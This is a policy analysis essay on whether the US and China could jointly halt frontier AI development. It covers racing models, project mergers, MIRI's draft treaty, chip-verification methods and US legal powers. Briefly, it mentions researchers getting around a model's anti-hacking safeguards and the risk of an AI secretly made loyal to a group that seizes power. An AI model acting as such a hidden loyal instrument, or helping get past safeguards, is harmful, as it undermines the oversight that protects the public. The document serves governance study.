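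Secrecy and automated research could extend these periods by years. Followers might instead take less time than the table shows, because they could avoid many of the leader's failed experiments and increase their budgets once they knew the system was possible. If the first developer published the weights, or somebody stole and released them, anyone with enough chips could run the system immediately.

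## Why few developers could make a two-country agreement easier, and where the argument fails

People who infer from the small number of developers that two governments could control the technology rely on five premises:

1. Few organisations can build a fully automating AI system.
2. Nearly all of them answer to the US or the Chinese government.
3. Each government can restrain the developers under its jurisdiction.
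4. Each country would gain more from mutual restraint than from a race.
5. Each country can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

A count of developers supports only the first two premises. Five to seven developers are serious candidates to build the system first, and an agreement would need to cover 11 to 15, all of them American or Chinese except Mistral. Both premises will weaken as the cost of building such a system falls.

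According to theories of cooperation in economics and political science, having few developers should make restraint easier to achieve and to check. But the number of developers is not direct evidence that a government can control them or would choose restraint. A government might be unable to stop even one developer, because it lacks the legal power or depends on the company. It might also have complete control over its developers and still prefer to race the other country.

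### Why small groups cooperate more easily

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in a group benefits from a public good, such as clean air, whether or not they helped provide it, so each member would rather leave that to the others. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for very small groups, because each member receives a large share of the benefit.

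Suppose a country gives up 30 units of benefit by holding back, and its restraint produces 100 units for the world. A country that receives half of those gains 50, so it will hold back even if nobody else does. A country that receives a twentieth gains only 5, so it will leave the effort to others. In an entry for the Dictionary of Economics, Olson adds that larger groups can also succeed if they have "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that apply only to particular members. Having only two parties also helps because, if they can coordinate on whether to act together, neither can free-ride on the other unless one of them is altruistic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Free Rider Problem*).

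The political scientist Kenneth Oye argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that agreements between states get harder as more states take part, partly because negotiations become more complicated. Two parties have one relationship to manage, while 15 have 105. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments resolved, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many.

A larger group is also more likely to include a member that is reckless or cannot control its own officials and companies. If each party has a 95% chance of complying for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 90% for two parties and 46% for 15. It is also harder to punish only the cheat in a large group than between two parties. If one of twenty countries cheated and another resumed AI development to punish it, that would harm the other 18 as well, and the whole agreement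 might collapse.

Research on actual groups gives Olson less support. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. In the laboratory experiments behind *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. These findings matter less for a halt to AI development, because a group can provide a public good even if a few members don't contribute, whereas a single capable developer can defeat a halt.

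The number of parties is only one of three conditions for cooperation in Oye's account. The others are the gains each side expects and the "shadow of the future", the prospect of dealing with the other side again. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect retaliation next year, but one that reached superintelligence by breaking an AI agreement might never have to fear it.

Oye suggests dividing a large commitment into small steps and linking it to other issues. The United States and China could tie a limit on AI development to trade and renew it every few months, as long as both had complied. Neither country would gain much from a single breach, unless AI research became so fast that a secret project could win the race before the next renewal.

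### How risk changes with the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

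If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

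or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team. Again, the maximum is 1. The table applies the model to a race with full enmity (*e* = 1) in which differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as precautions (*μ* = 2).

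| Teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 15 | 87% | 88% | 88% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values, so only the direction of the changes is informative. With full information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. Halving the enmity among five teams cuts it almost as much, to 45%. Better relations between the United States and China might therefore reduce the risk about as much as having several fewer developers.

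Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes more risks when it knows it has a close competitor. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on inspection, because each country would learn how close the other was and would still know it if the agreement broke down. But the model leaves out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

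The model also supports a common objection to the argument from small numbers, which is that two close rivals may race harder than many unequal ones. When everyone's capability is known, only the gap between first and second matters. At full enmity, a leader 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 10% whether it has one rival or twenty, and a leader 0.5 ahead chooses 50%. A small field helps because the average gap between the top two teams, *μ* ÷ (*n* + 1), is larger, but a particular pair can still be very close.

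Anthropic and OpenAI, currently the closest rivals, are both American, so the US government could ease the competition between them without China's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's plan for an international slowdown put coordination with China first.

### Whether to merge the Western projects

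Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A single American project would end the race between American companies and have more compute than any of them. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together were using roughly three times as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, even counting smuggled chips. A bigger lead would give the project more time to stop and work on safety before China caught up.

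Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects would do more harm than good. China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal the American model. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had created it to beat China would find pausing it politically difficult. Forethought thinks regulation could limit the race between separate companies, which might also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and scrutinising one another's systems.

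A merger could make theft harder, because there would be fewer security systems to attack and the government could help protect them. But the merged project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps sooner, and if it were big enough, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Companies would no longer compete to sell the public their best systems cheaply. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover that someone had secretly made the system loyal to a small group, which could then use it to seize power. The project could have checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that they would still constrain it once it had become very powerful.

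On the other hand, every independent project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41%. The real increase over a single project's 10% would probably be smaller, because developers use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes.

Under an agreement with China, a single US project would be simpler to inspect than five. But the US government would then be limiting its own programme instead of regulating private companies. Forethought also expects that merging the projects would intensify the race with China. If that happened, the two countries would have less reason to cooperate.

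### What one company can do alone

In November 2026 Anthropic showed how far a single developer might go when it postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

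The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic continued its other research, so much of the progress it would have made in those weeks can still happen.

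The estimate therefore shows the weakness of a narrow measure as much as the weakness of acting alone. The same forecasters expect a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a developer cannot use a new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

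Even if one company stopped completely, the effect would be limited if its rivals carried on. If Anthropic closed its laboratory for good, OpenAI would reach Anthropic's present level within months, and the most advanced systems would then keep improving, although with one fewer company developing them.

Amodei answers that a company can influence its rivals by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down much, whereas a rival that copied a long delay might fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in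 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also gives its competitors a reason to race towards superintelligence.

### Whether both countries would gain from a halt

The premise that both countries would gain depends heavily on how dangerous their governments think the system is. Suppose that a country values building the system first, without a disaster, at 1, and values both a disaster and a rival's success at 0. It values a halt by both countries at 0.6. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. These invented values give the following results:

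| Chance that the first system causes a disaster | Both halt | Both race | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both countries do better under a mutual halt than in a race at all three levels of risk. But at 20%, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the halt will hold only if the countries can detect and punish breaches. At 50%, each country will keep to the halt if it trusts the other to do the same, but will race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. At 100%, neither country can gain by building the system.

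The last row is close to physicist Max Tegmark's position in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the competition a "suicide race" that both countries lose if either builds AGI, because he thinks developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark proposes that each country set its own safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Developers could not deploy a system, including AGI, until they had quantitative evidence that it was safe. The United States and China would then have a reason to align their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

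Tegmark's comparison with medicines has a weakness, because a country that bans uncontrollable AI is still exposed to one built elsewhere, whereas a ban on an unsafe drug protects a country's own patients even if other countries sell it. A government that shares Tegmark's view of the risk has no reason to build the system and a strong reason to want its rival to stop too, but one that puts the risk at 20% would race to build it.

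The leader may also have too much to lose from a halt. If the United States expected an 80% chance of winning and put the risk of disaster at 20%, racing would be worth 0.64 to it, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get from a halt. For China, with a 20% chance of winning, racing would be worth only 0.16. With the same chance of winning, the United States would prefer a halt only if it put the risk of disaster above 25%.

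A halt would be more attractive to the leader if existing AI were very valuable. Semafor's *View* argues that even if frontier development stopped now, current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth. In this example, raising the value of a halt from 0.6 to 0.7 would change the American choice.

China might suspect that a limit was really meant to keep it behind. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The state-run Global Times described his call for a slowdown as an attempt to "curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, combine its developers into a national champion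 or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. They recommend that Washington make clear it does not intend to undermine China's government.

The design of the limit would also matter. If the two countries froze their chip stocks, the United States would keep at least seven times as much compute as China. If they capped capability at today's frontier, Chinese developers could draw level within about a year. Beijing would therefore see a chip freeze as containment, and Washington would see a capability cap as favouring China. The two governments could try to offset these concerns with concessions on other issues, such as chip sales or trade, which is the kind of linkage Oye recommends.

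### When a third country arrives

An agreement between the US and China may fail once a third country can build the system. That country would benefit from American and Chinese restraint without accepting any limits, and its developers could catch up while American and Chinese developers were held back. If either the US or China resumed development to punish the third country, it would also release the other from the agreement.

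In the short term this danger is small, because Mistral, the closest candidate, has far less compute than the leaders and depends on American chips. But some proposed agreements would last much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would reduce the risk of one group dominating everyone else, but it would also add participants that the agreement would have to bind.

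The United States and China could use selective incentives to get other countries to join, for example by selling advanced chips only to countries that accepted the same limits. They would have to act together, because a country refused by one could otherwise turn to the other. Tegmark expects them to cooperate on this once both have adopted strict standards, since each would want to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules.

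### The dispute over feasibility

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants a slower pace, and thinks democratic governments and companies should manage it together, alongside talks with China.

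Lifland disagrees mainly about how long the safety work will take. If developers needed six more months to learn how to control superintelligence, the United States could slow down alone and probably still finish first, since Amodei puts China 6 to 12 months behind. If they needed five years, the United States could not slow down for long enough unless China did too. The AI Futures Project expects the work to take many years, so it wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

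The payoff table suggests that they also disagree about risk, and neither side can settle that disagreement by counting developers. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, in which case the leader has little reason to accept a halt.

Brundage and Werner expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because it already has the engineers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. They still favour an agreement on safeguards against catastrophic accidents and misuse, similar to the arms control treaties and hotlines that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to during decades of competition. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the United States can keep a monopoly, but a weaker reason to rule out a mutual halt, because a country can agree not to build something it is able to build.

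An agreement need not assume goodwill, although Semafor compares the AI Futures Project's plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit large training runs and dangerous research but leave current AI applications available. Verification is central to their draft because they assume that the two countries do not trust each other.

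## What inspectors would have to watch

OpenAI rents its chips, so inspectors checking whether it kept to a limit would have to visit other companies' data centres. If the five leading American developers merged, inspectors would deal with one management instead of five but would still have to visit the same buildings. A government could also cheat by setting up a secret project that appeared on no list of developers. How hard verification is therefore depends more on how many chips there are, how many sites hold them and how many people know how to use them than on the number of companies.

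### How many sites hold most of the chips

Nobody publishes a complete list of AI data centres, but figures for known sites allow a rough estimate of how many inspectors would have to watch. The world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Amazon's campus in Indiana, one of the largest sites at the time, had about 470,000. If every site had been that large, 24 of them would have held half the total. The number rises quickly if the average site is smaller.

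| Average size of a site (H100e) | Sites that hold half of the world's total | Sites that hold 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 470,000 | 24 | 38 |
| 200,000 | 55 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 176 |
| 50,000 | 220 | 352 |

The middle rows of the table are the most plausible, because SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e and Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000. Between 50 and 200 sites probably held half of the world's AI compute. All of China's chips, including the smuggled ones, would fill about 23 sites the size of Horinger, though many are probably at smaller sites.

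Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a best case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in which inspectors need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. They think it more likely that inspectors would have to watch many more, especially as training gets cheaper. They cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of power, not all of which contain AI chips. At the same computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Texas, 10 megawatts is enough for about 8,600 H100e.

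### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full treaty in fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would each have a veto on its Executive Council, and a technical body would track chips and training runs.

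The main limits apply to the size of a training run. The costs below assume the same rental price and chip speed as the earlier estimate for Grok 4.

| Training run | Rule | Cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | $1.9 million |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | $190,000 |
| Above 10²² FLOP but below the bans | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve | $19,000 |
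| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | – |

The ban would cover far more than frontier models. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times as large as the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run for Mistral's Large 4 was about 20 times as large. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded that limit in mid-2025. Developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP had trained an average of nearly three each. At the same ratio, 18 to 36 developers would have trained a model that the treaty would ban. The number is almost certainly higher now, since such a run costs only about $1.9 million.

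Nobody has counted the developers that train models above 10²² FLOP, but at $19,000 a run there are probably thousands. Sixteen H100s can train one in about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve each run in writing. This rule could create much more work than the ban, unless the technical body made broad exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, which the treaty would allow.

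The limits may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they thought models trained with that much compute were safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. If software has improved tenfold a year since then, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves about as much as one of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP did in August 2025. To keep the same margin of safety, negotiators would have to set a lower limit, which would apply to even more developers.

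To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100e into sites it had declared to the technical body. Large data centres could stay where they were, and the owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely. Smaller clusters are harder to find. The times in the next table are based on chips working at half their peak 8-bit speed, the same assumption Scher and colleagues make.

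| Size of cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's run | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 19 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Difficult |

A cheat could therefore break the ban within two weeks using a cluster that inspectors might never find. But to match a frontier training run in a reasonable time, the cheat would need either a cluster that inspectors would easily find or many small clusters working together.

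Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build better models with less compute. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Two governments could realistically keep track of that many people. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and roughly a million work for the most important chip companies. A million would be too many to track.

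Under the treaty, if one leading country suspected the other of hiding a site, it could request a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China would at first be the council's only members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be a strong warning, but the other country would still not know what was inside the site.

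### What each method can show

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to get each verification method ready. Their estimates date from November 2024.

| Method | What it can show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Under a year |
| Site inspections | That the declared chips are there | Under a year |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2 to 4 years |
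| Limits on connections between chips | That a group of chips cannot join a large training run | Under a year |
| Repeating samples of declared work | That the chips did what their owner declared | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What each chip is doing | 2 to 5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects, sites and research | Under a year |
| Satellites | Large buildings and power lines | Under a year |

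New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. For the millions of chips already in use, they would have to rely on sales records, owners' declarations and police work. Inspectors could also locate a chip by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make another device answer in its place.

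At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The number of sites and inspectors is manageable by the standards of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If the United States and China each kept two inspectors at each of 500 data centres, they would need 2,000 people in total.

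It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. In training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's parameters, whereas chips that run a finished model need to send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, slow connections would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat the limit.

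Inspectors could also repeat small samples of the work that an owner had declared and check whether the results matched. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which could take years to build because each country would want to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, proposes such a data centre together with special-purpose hardware. It concludes that countries could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles.

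Methods that need new hardware have progressed slowly. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance on secure chips since a 2024 study had estimated that they would take two to five years. Until the chips are ready, governments can often make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can read the code on a chip does not need a secure processor to find out what the chip is doing. But the code and the model's parameters are what each country most wants to hide from the other, so governments may find the methods that are ready soonest the hardest to accept.

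Interviews and intelligence work are the main ways to find what a government has not declared. Whistleblowers could report hidden chips or banned research, and the draft treaty would offer them asylum. Satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100e or more from its size, electrical equipment and waste heat, but they cannot easily tell an AI data centre from one used for other work.

### What inspectors could miss

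A state could divide a large training run among small sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips could do the work of one with 100,000, perhaps at 30% higher cost, which a government could easily afford. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each cluster. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and many ordinary data centres have that much power. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill about 130 such clusters.

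This problem gets worse every year as training takes less compute. If the compute needed for a given model fell tenfold a year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years, and inspectors might not find them. The draft treaty limits research mainly for this reason. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI, and inspectors would have little to look for apart from the people themselves.

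Open-weight models that are already public would also stay in use. The treaty would limit only how much further people could train them.

The treaty concentrates on training because, when Scher and colleagues wrote it, running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has changed, so inspectors may now also have to check what finished models are being used for. That is much harder, because a chip may run the same program whether a customer is using it to write software or a laboratory is using it to improve its next model.

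### What an agreement is for, and how it ends

Two countries have to agree on why they imposed a limit before they can decide when to lift it. A government that feared losing control of AI might wait for proof that developers could control it, while one that feared mass unemployment might wait for a plan to support displaced workers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending once it had succeeded, and their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

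Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but experts might disagree about how much was enough. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents or misuse, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

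Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

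The MIRI draft has no end date and would make leaving much harder. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China do this. If either left with its chips intact, it could use 100,000 of them to match Grok 4's training run in two months, so Finke's four-month notice might be most of the warning the other country got. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

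### Whether compliance can be verified

David Sacks, one of President Trump's top AI advisers, says the United States could not check whether China was keeping its promises. Unlike with the Soviet Union, he said in September 2026, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said that China had already rejected a slowdown. Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that in May he thought it was worth exploring common interests with China but expected limited results.

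Ten months before Sacks spoke, Scher and colleagues argued the opposite, that verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart also think countries could verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, but only with strong political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. A later article in the newsletter amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that the right tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include Chinese and Western researchers, expect verification to widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

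Sacks is largely right that the United States could verify little from outside China. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 5,000 chips, and they could not show what the chips in a larger cluster were doing. Inspectors inside Chinese data centres could verify more, contrary to what Sacks may have meant, because they could use existing technology to count chips and restrict the connections between them. China would have to let them in, and the United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to the buildings that hold its best models. Even then, neither country could be sure of finding every small cluster.

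The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and China could likewise start by limiting only training runs that need around 100,000 chips. Checking this limit would require far less intrusion than checking a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller developers could carry on. But the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training became cheaper, and each reduction would make the limit harder to verify.

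## What Washington and Beijing can impose on their developers, and what they have agreed

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in a day, using a legal power that may not have covered them. No US law clearly lets the government stop a company from training a model. The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles, though its published rules also apply mainly to services offered to the public. No agreement between the two governments so far restricts AI development.

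### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick reportedly issued it after a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

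The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters of this kind about chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for a worldwide ban. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

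Export law governs who may receive a technology, so it is a poor tool for stopping an American company from developing one. It could still slow a laboratory down by barring its foreign researchers from using the laboratory's own models. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many foreign researchers the laboratory employed.

The government's other powers are no better suited to a lasting limit. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, finds the Defense Production Act and export rules promising for some kinds of oversight, but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Lawfare is more sceptical, arguing that courts would probably reject the use of emergency economic powers to make American companies submit their models for review, and that the Defense Production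 Act is also unlikely to provide a stable basis for such a requirement. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order to require model testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025.

Limits on research would be harder still to defend in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines two ways the government could constrain dangerous AI. Classifying research findings would run into the constitutional rules on prior restraint, which allow officials to forbid speech in advance only in narrow circumstances. The main obstacle to requiring developers to get approval before proceeding would be the procedures agencies must follow when they write rules. MIRI's draft treaty would need both kinds of power, since it restricts publication as well as training.

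Companies may comply with the government without a court ruling. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer of future frontier models, and that the administration's "voluntary" reviews are therefore not really voluntary. Ten days before the order, Trump had asked companies to give the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Anthropic, another developer announced it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

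This kind of pressure could probably stop one company for a few weeks. Holding five rich companies to a limit for several years would be harder, because each would have time to sue and a strong financial reason to do so.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not cap training. States cannot make agreements with China on their own, so their laws matter here mainly because they provide information about developers and because a federal law might replace them. The administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency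 Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give the federal government clearer powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of the bills in the table, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the Senate negotiators' proposal.

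| Bill | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, under revision in late November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Similar, with the company in charge of the switch | One senator blocked a quick vote in September |
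| Senate negotiators' proposal | Developers must show they are taking reasonable precautions, and government auditors could test their products | Talks stalled in late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | Sponsors announced it in September |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what an agreement with China would require, because it would regulate the development of models as well as their sale and has sponsors from both parties. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But its power to suspend development is meant for emergencies, and a halt agreed with China would require the government to stop every capable developer, including those whose work posed no imminent risk. The act would need a clause allowing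 the secretary to enforce an international limit, and no such clause appears in the published descriptions of the bill.

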